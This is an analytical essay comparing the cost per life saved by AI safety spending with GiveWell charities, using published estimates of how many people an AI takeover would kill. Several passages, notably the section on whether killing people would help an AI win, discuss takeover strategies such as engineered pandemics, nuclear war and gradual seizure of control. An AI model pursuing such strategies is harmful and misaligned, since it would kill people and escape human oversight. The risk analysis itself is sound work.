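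One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on the site of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found the argument's structure reasonable but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%, far below Greenblatt's 85%. Replacing the 85% with 12.5% and keeping his other numbers raises the mean death share to about 93% and lowers the cost to about $405 per life (own arithmetic), close to the result for MIRI's view. The disagreement over whether an AI would care even a little therefore accounts for most of the difference between Greenblatt and MIRI on the death toll, but it does not quite double the cost per life saved.

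### Would killing people help an AI win?

An AI's caring very slightly about people would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, since killing people might greatly improve its chances of winning. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is relatively weak, because it would find it harder to secure power while leaving its opponents alive. An AI that had won only partial control might also kill people to keep it. Earlier failed attempts could cause more deaths, especially if there were many rogue systems and one of them stood to gain from a pandemic. He notes that some measures could prevent such deaths even if they did not stop a takeover in the long run. A near-termist would count that as a benefit.

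One commenter thought an AI's obvious strategy would be to kill nearly everyone. Once there were enough robots to keep industry running, an engineered virus would remove the risk of missile strikes, sabotage or a competing AI, and make every later step simpler. Greenblatt answered that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and that killing people early could provoke a stronger response, so an AI might do better to build up control gradually. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, AI systems take over and later kill most or all of humanity, and he argued that by then the killing makes almost no difference to their prospects.

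The comparison with coups is weak, as other commenters noted, because coup leaders want a population to rule, or at least to avoid sanctions. An AI with robots might need neither subjects nor trade. Greenblatt's better point is to ask how much each additional death would help the AI. It might gain a lot by disabling armies, governments and data centres, but it isn't clear that killing 90% of people would improve its chances much over killing 30%. Another commenter suggested that an AI could set off a nuclear war, but Greenblatt guessed that a large exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, including deaths from any nuclear winter.

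If the takeover killed 50% of people on average, twice his estimate, the overall death share would be about 67% and the cost about $560 per life saved (own arithmetic). Someone who thinks he is too optimistic about the takeover should therefore find AI safety spending cheaper per life saved than he does, if they think the spending can still prevent takeovers at Lifland's price.

### What Greenblatt counts as death

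Greenblatt counts some people as dead even though their bodies would still be alive. He counts it as a death if an AI changes someone, without their informed consent, into an extremely different person with wildly different preferences. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He also counts uploading someone against their will as a death, unless they would accept it after reflection. He does not count voluntary uploading, even if it destroys the person's body.

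One commenter thought many people, particularly religious people who expect their souls to live on, would find being uploaded and kept in an alien zoo more frightening than dying. Another said that a person whose scan is never run is effectively dead. Greenblatt accepted this, but expected an AI that kept scans to run some of them. He did not think the treatment of involuntary uploads made a big difference to his numbers.

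GiveWell's figures concern ordinary deaths. To make Greenblatt's 50% comparable, we would have to remove the brain-rewiring cases and add voluntary uploads whose bodies did not survive. He gives no separate probability for either, so we can't calculate the adjustment. He also notes that survivors might face fates as bad as death or worse, which a count of deaths leaves out.

A smaller problem is that his definition of extinction covers any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, yet he counts each one as killing everyone now alive. If many of the extinctions came late, the average share of people alive today who are killed would be below 50%.

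### Christiano's probabilities

In 2023 Christiano published a set of probabilities for bad outcomes from AI, partly because people kept confusing the chance of dying with the chance of a bad future. Most of these probabilities cover the ten years after someone builds powerful AI, by which he meant AI that could make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
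| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die | 20% |
| Most humans die through a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 46% |

The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future during a period of rapid change, such as a permanent dystopia. He advised readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another.

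The mean death share is the 20% chance that most people die divided by the 46% chance of irreversible damage. If "most" meant everyone, the share would be 43% and the reference estimate would rise to about $860 per life saved. If it meant just over half, and nobody died in any other case, the share would be 22% and the cost about $1,725 (own arithmetic). Christiano later explained that by "most" he meant more than half, and that his probability was fairly close to the average fraction of humanity he expected to die. He therefore expected deaths in the less lethal outcomes to roughly offset survivors in the more lethal ones, which points to the lower cost of $860.

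Nine of his 20 percentage points come from disasters other than a takeover, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, whether caused directly by AI or occurring during the upheaval that follows it. An estimate that counts only takeover deaths leaves out almost half of the risk of mass death he estimated. The table shows the remaining 11 points, first as a share of all irreversible damage and then as a share of takeovers alone.

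| Deaths counted | Compared with | Mean death share (own arithmetic) | Cost per life saved (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, 20 points | All irreversible damage, 46 points | 22% to 43% | $860 to $1,725 |
| Takeover only, 11 points | All irreversible damage, 46 points | 12% to 24% | $1,570 to $3,140 |
| Takeover only, 11 points | Takeovers, 22 points | 25% to 50% | $750 to $1,500 |

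Ord's 10% is a probability for unaligned AI, so the last row matches it best. If everyone died in half of all takeovers and no one died in the rest, the share would be 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. The middle row mixes a narrow count of deaths with a broad count of catastrophes, which makes AI safety look almost as expensive as vitamin A supplements. The nine points for other disasters help the case for AI safety spending only if the spending reduces them. Research on keeping AI systems under control might do little to prevent a war between states that use AI.

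Using Christiano's probabilities instead of Ord's brings the cost below the reference estimate, as Levin's did. Across all his scenarios, an average of 20% of humanity dies, or 1.6 billion expected deaths. Reducing that by 1% for $3 billion would save 16 million lives at about $190 each, or about $340 each if the spending reduced only the takeover deaths (own arithmetic).

### What Christiano has said since

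Christiano does not always separate the chance of a takeover from its death toll. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), he said on a 2023 podcast that there was "something like a 10-20% chance of AI takeover" with many or most humans dead. That figure covers a takeover and mass death together, so it is closer in meaning to his 11% than to his 22%.

In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die". He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These estimates follow a discussion of losing control, so they appear to describe that risk and not the chance of mass death.

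He sounded more alarmed two months later. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was nearer to 10% than 1%. In lectures that month, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he did not expect them to go quite that fast.

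The journalist who covered the lectures in *Driverless* (Wells 2026) summarised the message as "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano was more guarded at the start of the first lecture, where he called it "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover or shortly afterwards, and accepted that people might survive. But he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. That would put AI ahead of cancer and heart disease, which is hard to reconcile with the view that takeovers kill few people, unless a takeover is almost certain.

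None of these statements gives a new average death toll, so the 2023 figures are still the only ones that fit the calculation. His 15% risk over three years, combined with a death share of 50% and Lifland's other inputs, gives a cost of $500 per life (own arithmetic). But Lifland spread his $3 billion over 30 years, so most of that money would come too late if the danger arrives within three.

### When the difference between 25% and 90% matters

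Greenblatt does not think his disagreement with MIRI should change most decisions. He writes that, on typical worldviews, expecting a takeover to kill 25% of people rather than 90% should make little difference to what someone does. Christiano has said much the same about his own priorities.

For a longtermist this is right, because Greenblatt expects a takeover to make the long-run future much worse whether or not people survive it.

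For a near-termist using Lifland's inputs, AI safety spending saves a life for about $417 if a catastrophe kills 90% of people and $1,500 if it kills 25%. Both figures are lower than those for all four of GiveWell's programmes, so Greenblatt's remark holds for anyone who accepts Lifland's extinction-only estimate of $375. It also holds for anyone who thinks that estimate should be above $4,050, because AI safety then costs more than the $4,500 programme at either death share. If the estimate is between $1,125 and $4,050, the death share determines whether AI safety or the $4,500 programme is cheaper (own arithmetic). Those bounds are roughly three to eleven times Lifland's estimate, which is within the error he allowed for.

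The difference can also matter to a near-termist choosing between catastrophic risks. Lifland estimated that preventing nuclear war costs $1,250 per life saved, which already accounted for survivors. Saving a life through AI safety costs a third of that if AI takeovers kill 90% of people, but slightly more than $1,250 if they kill 25% (own arithmetic).

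## The view that most people survive under AI rule

Some people who worry about an AI takeover expect most of humanity to survive it. If we count only lives saved, this view is the least favorable to AI safety spending, because preventing a takeover that kills nobody saves no lives.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, holds a version of this view. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, asked why people concerned with the far future now give more attention to dangers that humanity would survive, such as a few people seizing extreme power. MacAskill commented that in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity, "the human species continues". When another commenter asked whether he meant the most likely worlds, he replied that if AI does disempower humanity, he puts the chance of the species surviving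 past 2100 above 50%, and maybe at 80% or more.

Like Greenblatt, he argues that sparing people would take a tiny share of an AI's resources. He also expects people in most such worlds to feel "pretty fine" about having lost control, though he says his argument doesn't depend on this.

MacAskill also gives a chance of less than 1% that some event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. This excludes cases where AI systems kill everyone and then settle the galaxy, or where a pandemic kills everyone but another intelligent species later evolves. The figure therefore doesn't indicate how many people now alive would die.

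The 80% figure is more useful. If nobody dies in those cases and extinction kills everyone now alive in the other 20%, an average of 20% of people die. This raises the reference estimate to $1,875 per life saved, still less than half of the programme's $4,500 (own arithmetic).

This lead is not secure. The programme that saves a life for $4,500 is cheaper than AI safety if Lifland's extinction-only estimate should be above $900 instead of $375. It is also cheaper if the chance of survival is above about 92%. At a 95% chance, for example, AI safety costs $7,500 per life (own arithmetic).

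Ord's 10% covers only existential catastrophes, which leads to an adjustment in the other direction. If people feel fine about losing control because their lives and prospects are good, Ord might not count the outcome as a catastrophe. If half of MacAskill's 80 percentage points are like this, extinction makes up 20 of the remaining 60 points, and the cost falls to $1,125 (own arithmetic).

### A species can survive while most of its members die

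A species survives if a few thousand of its members do, so most people could die without humanity going extinct. The argument so far assumes instead that nobody dies unless everyone does. MacAskill's argument is about an AI keeping "some humans around", and several of the motives he lists would need only a small population. For example, an AI might keep people for scientific experiments or to honour promises it made to the humans who helped it. Hutchinson similarly calls humanity fairly resilient even to shocks that kill the vast majority of people. That resilience makes extinction less likely, but it doesn't prevent those deaths.

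The table keeps the chance of extinction at 20% and varies the death toll in the other 80% of cases.

| Average share of people who die when the species survives | Mean death share (own arithmetic) | Cost per life saved (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | $1,875 |
| 5% | 24% | $1,560 |
| 35% | 48% | $780 |
| 99% | 99% | $380 |

Greenblatt estimates that takeovers short of extinction would kill 35% of people on average. He puts the chance of extinction at 25%, so he and MacAskill nearly agree on how likely humanity is to survive. The difference between "half of humanity dies" and "most people survive" therefore depends on how many people die if humanity survives, and MacAskill gave no figure for that. His remark about people feeling fine suggests a low one, since survivors would hardly feel fine about a takeover that had killed a third of humanity.

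MacAskill's figure counts any extinction up to 2100, and late ones would lower the death share.

Another commenter, Linch, mostly agreed with MacAskill but found a 35% death rate implausible. Linch thought a toll below 5% or above 95% was more likely, even in very violent takeovers. This is close to Levin's view, and it may be right about any single takeover, but the formula uses only the average death rate. If a third of takeovers killed 97% of people and the rest killed 4%, the average would be 35%, even though no single takeover had a death rate close to 35% (own arithmetic). A toll of 97% would also leave about 240 million people alive, so it could fall within MacAskill's 80%.

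### Looking for precedents

MacAskill reasons about what an AI would want. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff instead tried to estimate the danger of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) from precedents. He collected reference classes, which are sets of past events that the arrival of such an AI might resemble. The frequency of disaster in each class gives a prior, a starting estimate to adjust using more specific arguments.

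He chose classes in which we could plausibly have put the arrival of superhuman AI before knowing its outcome. For each, he estimated the chance of human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, or both. These are his averages for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| New species with superior abilities | 6.7% | 6.0% |
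| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | none given |
| Governments and companies | none given | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | none given |
| Weighted average | 3.75% | 15.7% |

He weighted estimates equally by default, but gave less weight to those that largely repeated one another and more to those he found convincing. He gave the most weight to new species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the other classes.

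These numbers depend heavily on judgement, as the species class shows. About half of all megafauna (large animal) species died out soon after humans arrived. But other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions they had caused. He therefore also divided the 50% by the eight species of great ape, which gives about 6%, and by the roughly 450 species of primate, which gives 0.1%. Someone who thinks that only humans resemble a superintelligence would keep the 50%.

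He also had to decide how fast an AI would act. A newly evolved species does almost nothing in its first fifty years, but an AI might do as much thinking in that time as all humans have done so far. He gave each assumption half the weight.

### Why control comes out so much higher than extinction

Freitas-Groff reports mean priors of about 0.03% to 4% for extinction and 16% to 26% for control. He calls this gap a distinctive result of the exercise. It appears to support MacAskill, seeming to show that powerful newcomers usually take over without wiping out those already there.

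The table doesn't support that reading. In the species class, extinction is slightly more common than control. The gap appears because the two averages include different classes. The extinction average includes asteroids, exploding stars and car recalls, which almost never threaten everyone. The control average includes governments, companies and automation, which already have a large share of the economy. Partial control also counts, so an AI that ran a tenth of the economy would add to the control average, while a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would add nothing to the extinction average.

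A 16% share of resources is also different from a 16% chance of takeover. People willingly hand resources to governments and companies, and AI systems could do a third of the world's work while humans stayed in charge. Freitas-Groff points out that AI control could even increase human potential.

Some of his evidence on control is much grimmer, such as the 69% average fall in wildlife populations since 1970. Most of those species still exist, so he treats the decline as evidence about control rather than extinction. If the human population fell similarly, a near-termist would want to know how much of the fall came from people being killed.

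In the forum post for *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he wrote that the exercise had lowered his estimate of extinction risk, but that he ultimately put all these probabilities above the priors, which he did not offer as forecasts.

### What the priors imply for the cost per life

If an AI catastrophe means AI taking control, and people die only if humanity goes extinct, then the average share of people killed in a catastrophe is the probability of extinction divided by the probability of AI control. Freitas-Groff does not make this calculation, and his figures were not designed for it, so the results are only illustrative.

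His highest mean for extinction, 4%, is 15% to 25% of his figures for control. At that share, the reference estimate becomes $1,500 to $2,440 per life, and AI safety still saves lives more cheaply than all four GiveWell programmes. His lowest mean, 0.03%, is 0.1% to 0.2% of his figures for control. At that share, AI safety costs at least $200,000 per life, more than forty times as much as the $4,500 programme (own arithmetic).

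The range is so wide partly because it mixes two kinds of average. The 4% and the 16% are arithmetic means, the ordinary kind. The 0.03% and the 26% are geometric means, which he calculates by multiplying odds together, so a single class with a tiny probability greatly lowers the result. The next table compares averages of the same kind and adds his figures for other periods.

| Period | Death share and cost, arithmetic means (own arithmetic) | Death share and cost, geometric means (own arithmetic) |
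|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 7%, $5,080 | 0.9%, $43,800 |
| Fifty years | 24%, $1,570 | 0.1%, $300,000 |
| No time limit | 15%, $2,490 | 4%, $9,500 |

With arithmetic means, AI safety saves lives more cheaply than every GiveWell programme in two rows, but in the ten-year row it is cheaper only than bed nets. With geometric means, it is more expensive than all the programmes in every row. The $300,000 figure is suspect, though, because it depends on the 26% estimate for control over fifty years. The matching estimates are 0.8% for ten years and 3% with no time limit, and it is hard to see how an AI's eventual share could be so much smaller than its share after fifty years.

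The arithmetic mean suits this problem better than the geometric mean. Someone might be unsure whether superhuman AI is more like a new species, with a 7% chance of extinction, or an asteroid, with a 0.005% chance. If they think each comparison is equally likely to be right, their overall estimate of the chance of extinction is 3.5%. The geometric mean would give about 0.2%, as though they had nearly ruled out the species comparison (own arithmetic).

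We can also ignore control and replace Ord's 10% with the extinction prior. With a prior of 3.75%, spending $3 billion to cut the risk by a hundredth saves 3 million lives at $1,000 each. With the geometric mean of 0.032%, the cost per life saved is about $116,000 (own arithmetic). Both figures leave out deaths from catastrophes short of extinction, which the priors don't cover.

### If one catastrophe in ten is extinction

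A 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how much the comparison can depend on whether an AI catastrophe kills everyone. One commenter had sometimes seen claims that AI safety was cost-effective even without longtermism, and asked for a supporting analysis. Another suggested comparing two ways to spend $500 million. GiveWell's charities would save 100,000 people, at about $5,000 per life. Spending the money on AI safety would roughly double what Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had spent on it so far. To match GiveWell, that spending would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.00125 percentage points, or one in 80,000.

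The first commenter then proposed an 80% chance of AGI within our lifetimes, a 5% chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe, and a 10% chance that such a catastrophe means extinction. The last input was the share of the alignment problem that Open Philanthropy's money had solved, which the commenter put at 1%. If doubling the money solves another 1%, the fall in the chance of extinction is

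80% × 5% × 10% × 1% = 0.004%

Across 8 billion people, that is 320,000 lives at $1,560 each (own arithmetic), about three times as many as GiveWell's charities would save. Both commenters thought the comparison could go either way. The second noted that a threefold lead in such a speculative calculation might not justify preferring it to GiveWell's far better tested estimates.

The second commenter also saw that something was missing. If only a tenth of existential catastrophes are extinctions, the other nine tenths may kill a great many people, and preventing them would save lives too. Neither commenter worked this out, but it takes one extra step:

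mean death share = 10% + 90% × the average share who die in the other cases

| Average share who die in the other 90% of cases | Lives saved (own arithmetic) | Compared with GiveWell (own arithmetic) | Cost per life saved (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, as in the exchange | 320,000 | 3.2 times | $1,560 |
| 5% | 464,000 | 4.6 times | $1,080 |
| 35% | 1,328,000 | 13 times | $380 |

In the last row, about three quarters of the lives saved come from catastrophes that humanity survives. Someone can therefore agree with MacAskill that extinction is unlikely and still find that AI safety saves many more lives than the health charities.

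These costs are low partly because the commenters' inputs are more favorable to AI safety spending overall than Lifland's. If every catastrophe killed everyone, their inputs would give a cost of $156 per life, compared with his $375. Their 4% chance of catastrophe is less than half of Ord's 10%, but they assume that cutting the risk by 1% costs $500 million, while Lifland assumes $3 billion. With Lifland's inputs and a death share of 10%, AI safety would cost $3,750 per life, more than vitamin A supplements (own arithmetic).

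The assumption that $500 million would solve 1% of the problem is the weakest of the four inputs. The first commenter gave no evidence for it, and the second warned that the next $500 million would probably achieve less than the first. If the next $500 million solved only 0.1% of the problem, it would save 46,000 lives if the other catastrophes kill 5% of people, less than half as many as GiveWell's charities would save. If those catastrophes kill 35%, it would save 133,000, still more than the charities would (own arithmetic).

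## The view that partial die-offs are likelier than extinction

MacAskill's view leaves open how many people would die in the catastrophes that humanity survives. A 2022 forecasting tournament offers some evidence, because its organisers asked separately about AI killing everyone and AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. The participants thought extinction was unlikely and the smaller disaster was several times likelier. If an estimate starts from their probability of extinction, counting the smaller disasters too adds deaths and makes AI safety spending look cheaper per life saved.

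### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic events. The experts specialised in particular threats, such as AI or nuclear war, or in existential risk generally.

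From June to October 2022, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so on distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting the others' answers.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts.

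| What AI does by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

The expert medians come from about 30 AI specialists, because the other experts worked on different threats. Both questions concern events with no clear precedent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history has killed a tenth of the world's population within five years.

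An argument from the team discussions helps explain the gap between the two rows. Millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. That makes extinction less likely but doesn't protect people in cities. Participants also listed ways an AI could kill on a huge scale, including bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. Any of these could kill a tenth of humanity without coming close to killing everyone.

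In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a national security think tank, published a study concluding that it would be very hard for AI to cause human extinction. A RAND scientist made the case to a wider audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The comments on a rebuttal, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, include the argument that killing everyone would no longer be hard once an AI controlled the population, because it could order some people to kill others and would have no deadline.

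Like MacAskill's view, RAND's conclusion is compatible with most people dying while the species survives. It would substantially lower the expected death toll only if the obstacles that protect the last survivors also protected most other people.

### From two probabilities to a number of deaths

Extinction also kills more than a tenth of humanity, so the two forecasts overlap. Subtracting one from the other leaves the chance of a partial die-off, which is 1.75% for the superforecasters and 9% for the AI experts. (This ignores extinctions too slow to kill a tenth of humanity in any five years.) Let d be the average share of people killed in a partial die-off. Then:

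expected share killed = chance of extinction + chance of a partial die-off × d

The tournament's definition makes d at least 10%. If d is 10%, the expected share killed is 0.38% + 0.175% = 0.555% for the superforecasters and 3% + 0.9% = 3.9% for the experts. Out of 8 billion people, that is about 44 million and 312 million expected deaths, respectively (own arithmetic).

The true average must be higher, since it would equal 10% only if every partial die-off stopped exactly at the threshold. The table also uses 30%, a plausible middle value. Its figures rest on Lifland's assumption that $3 billion cuts the risk by a hundredth, with the same cut applied to extinction and partial die-offs.

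| Deaths counted | Cost per life, superforecasters (own arithmetic) | Cost per life, AI experts (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | $9,870 | $1,250 |
| Partial die-offs at 10% | $6,760 | $960 |
| Partial die-offs at 30% | $4,140 | $660 |

By the experts' estimates, AI safety spending saves lives more cheaply than all four GiveWell programmes, even if it prevents only extinction. If it also prevents partial die-offs, it costs even less per life saved.

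On the superforecasters' estimates, including partial die-offs can change the result. If only extinction is counted, AI safety costs more than twice as much per life saved as the $4,500 programme. If partial die-offs kill the minimum 10% of people on average, it still costs more than all four programmes. At 30%, it costs slightly less than the $4,500 programme and also less than bed nets ($5,500), but more than malaria medicine and vitamin A. To match the $4,500 programme, partial die-offs have to kill about 26% of people on average, compared with 17% for bed nets and 40% for vitamin A (own arithmetic).

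Someone persuaded by RAND might set the chance of extinction to zero and assume that all the catastrophes in the first row of the tournament table kill 30% of people on average. Saving a life would then cost $5,870 on the superforecasters' figures and $1,040 on the experts' (own arithmetic).

### How deadly is a typical partial die-off?

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has made a general argument for counting smaller catastrophes. Someone had multiplied a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction from a new AI model by 8 billion people to get 800,000 expected deaths. Grilo objected that this leaves out less severe catastrophes, which would add to the toll. He assumed that death tolls follow a power law, meaning that larger events become rarer at a steady rate. He took the rate from wars, where an event at least twice as deadly is about a third as likely. His expected toll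 was 67.6 million, about 85 times the original figure.

Grilo was right that smaller catastrophes add to the toll, but his estimate of how much they add is far too high. He used a power law, which needs a minimum toll, and chose the minimum that made the chance of 8 billion deaths equal 1 in 10,000. That minimum is 25.3 million, so his calculation assumes that the new model is certain to kill at least that many people, which nobody in the discussion had claimed.

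The tournament forecasts avoid this problem because they include a probability of reaching the 10% threshold at all. They also let us check whether the war curve suits AI. On that curve, about 2.5% of events that kill a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and of nuclear extinction at 0.074%, so about 1.9% of their nuclear catastrophes are extinctions, close to the war curve. For AI catastrophes, the proportion is 18% in the superforecasters' forecasts and 25% in the AI experts' forecasts (own arithmetic).

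They apparently see an AI catastrophe as a different kind of event from a very large war. *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* (Grilo, 2024) also uses a power law, and Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar point in reply to it. He warned that the very largest events are often bigger than such a curve predicts, especially when they have a different cause from the smaller ones. A powerful new technology could be such a cause. Grilo answered that the largest solar storms and wars are rarer than a power law predicts. As Cotton-Barratt noted, there are no data on catastrophes large enough to settle the question.

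To see how much the choice of curve matters for the superforecasters, we can keep the tournament's two probabilities and vary only the curve for the death tolls in between.

| Assumption about partial die-offs | Average share killed (own arithmetic) | Cost per life (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolls follow the war curve | 20% | $5,140 |
| Each doubling of the toll is equally likely | 39% | $3,530 |
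| Grilo's 2024 curve, fitted to the AI forecasts | 88% | $1,950 |

The last row is hard to believe. In his 2024 post, Grilo applied the power law to the ratio between the population before a catastrophe and the population after it. Between the two tournament questions, the number of survivors falls from about 7 billion to 5,000, while the probability falls only from 2.13% to 0.38%. A curve through both points must be very flat, and it implies that about 70% of partial die-offs would leave fewer than one person in ten alive (own arithmetic). The participants gave only these two points and may not have believed anything like the curve between them.

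The first two rows are more reasonable, and the middle value of 30% lies about halfway between them. But the $4,500 programme is cheaper than AI safety in one of these rows and more expensive in the other, so for anyone who accepts the superforecasters' probabilities, which is cheaper depends on the shape of the curve.

A smaller study provides some evidence for the middle value. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on forecasts. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The organisers also asked both groups for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

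If AI accounts for nearly all of the sceptics' 1%, we can compare that figure with the tournament superforecasters' 2.13%. About half of the catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people would then kill more than 60%. Partial die-offs would kill at least 28% of people on average, counting each at the minimum for its range, and saving a life would cost at most about $4,340 (own arithmetic). This is only a rough check because it combines answers from two groups of people.

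### Which forecasters to believe

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument, with incentives to persuade, barely changed either side's views. They found that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

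Accuracy on near-term questions doesn't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

The experts are probably not typical of their fields. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full report showing that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People willing to spend months debating existential risk may be unusually open to the idea that a catastrophe is coming.

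Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to expect less risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median forecasts were 0.088% for extinction and 1.82% for a catastrophe. On these forecasts, AI safety costs $42,600 per life saved if only extinction counts, and $6,170 if partial die-offs that kill 30% of people count too (own arithmetic). Partial die-offs account for most of the expected deaths, but even when they are included, the cost per life is higher than for any of GiveWell's programmes. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters may have scored well because they are a small social group who know one another's views.

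Medians also barely reflect the views of the most worried participants. Among superforecasters and experts who gave an answer above zero, about one in twenty put the chance of extinction from AI at 37% or more. These answers alone bring the combined average for both groups above 1.5%, which gives a cost below $2,500 per life without counting any partial die-offs (own arithmetic). The average makes sense for someone who thinks each participant is equally likely to be right, while the median is better for someone who suspects the extreme answers are mistakes.

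People's estimates of small probabilities can depend on how the question expresses them. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Even a tenfold effect would change the superforecasters' result more than partial die-offs do.

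The superforecasters place most of the risk after 2050, when many people now alive will have died. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%, about a third of their figure for 2100, and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 0.03%. If we count only deaths before 2050 and assume partial die-offs kill 30% of people, AI safety costs about $15,600 per life saved on the superforecasters' figures and $1,650 on the experts' (own arithmetic). This overstates the cost, since many of today's children will live into the 2080s, but using the figures for 2100 understates it.

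The superforecasters' low estimates partly reflect doubt that very advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI existed by 2070. Their median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without that assumption. At 1%, preventing extinction alone costs $3,750 per life (own arithmetic), less than the programme's $4,500. The survey question did not require AI to be the cause, so part of the 1% may come from other threats.

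In the same survey, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. The superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. But the question covered only existential risks, so malaria programmes were not an option.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about mass death from AI again between May and June 2026, in its regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the same threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. It reports the median expert's forecast for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

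| Scenario | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some respondents expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any event could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, many people may die in disasters below that threshold, which neither survey covered.

These forecasts don't separate extinction from partial die-offs. If every catastrophe kills only the minimum 10% of people, saving a life costs $18,750 under slow progress and $3,750 under rapid progress. If a quarter of the catastrophes are extinctions, as the tournament's AI experts thought, and the rest kill 30%, the costs fall to $3,950 and $790 (own arithmetic). On these assumptions, AI safety saves lives more cheaply than three of GiveWell's four programmes, even in the experts' slow scenario.

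The 2026 panel's estimate of 10% is close to the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. We can't tell from these estimates whether opinion has changed, because the panel consists of different people and its 10% applies only if progress is rapid.

### Surveys that merge extinction with disempowerment

The same calculation cannot be done with the most widely quoted survey figures, which come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that regularly surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers made predictions for the edition reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). One question asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused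 the question at a Harvard event, gives the researchers' median as 5% and mean as 16.2%.

AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate for the chance of extinction or permanent severe disempowerment had risen to 10% and the mean to 18%, according to Smartmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The question received 1,489 answers, and only about a tenth of the people contacted took part in the survey. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

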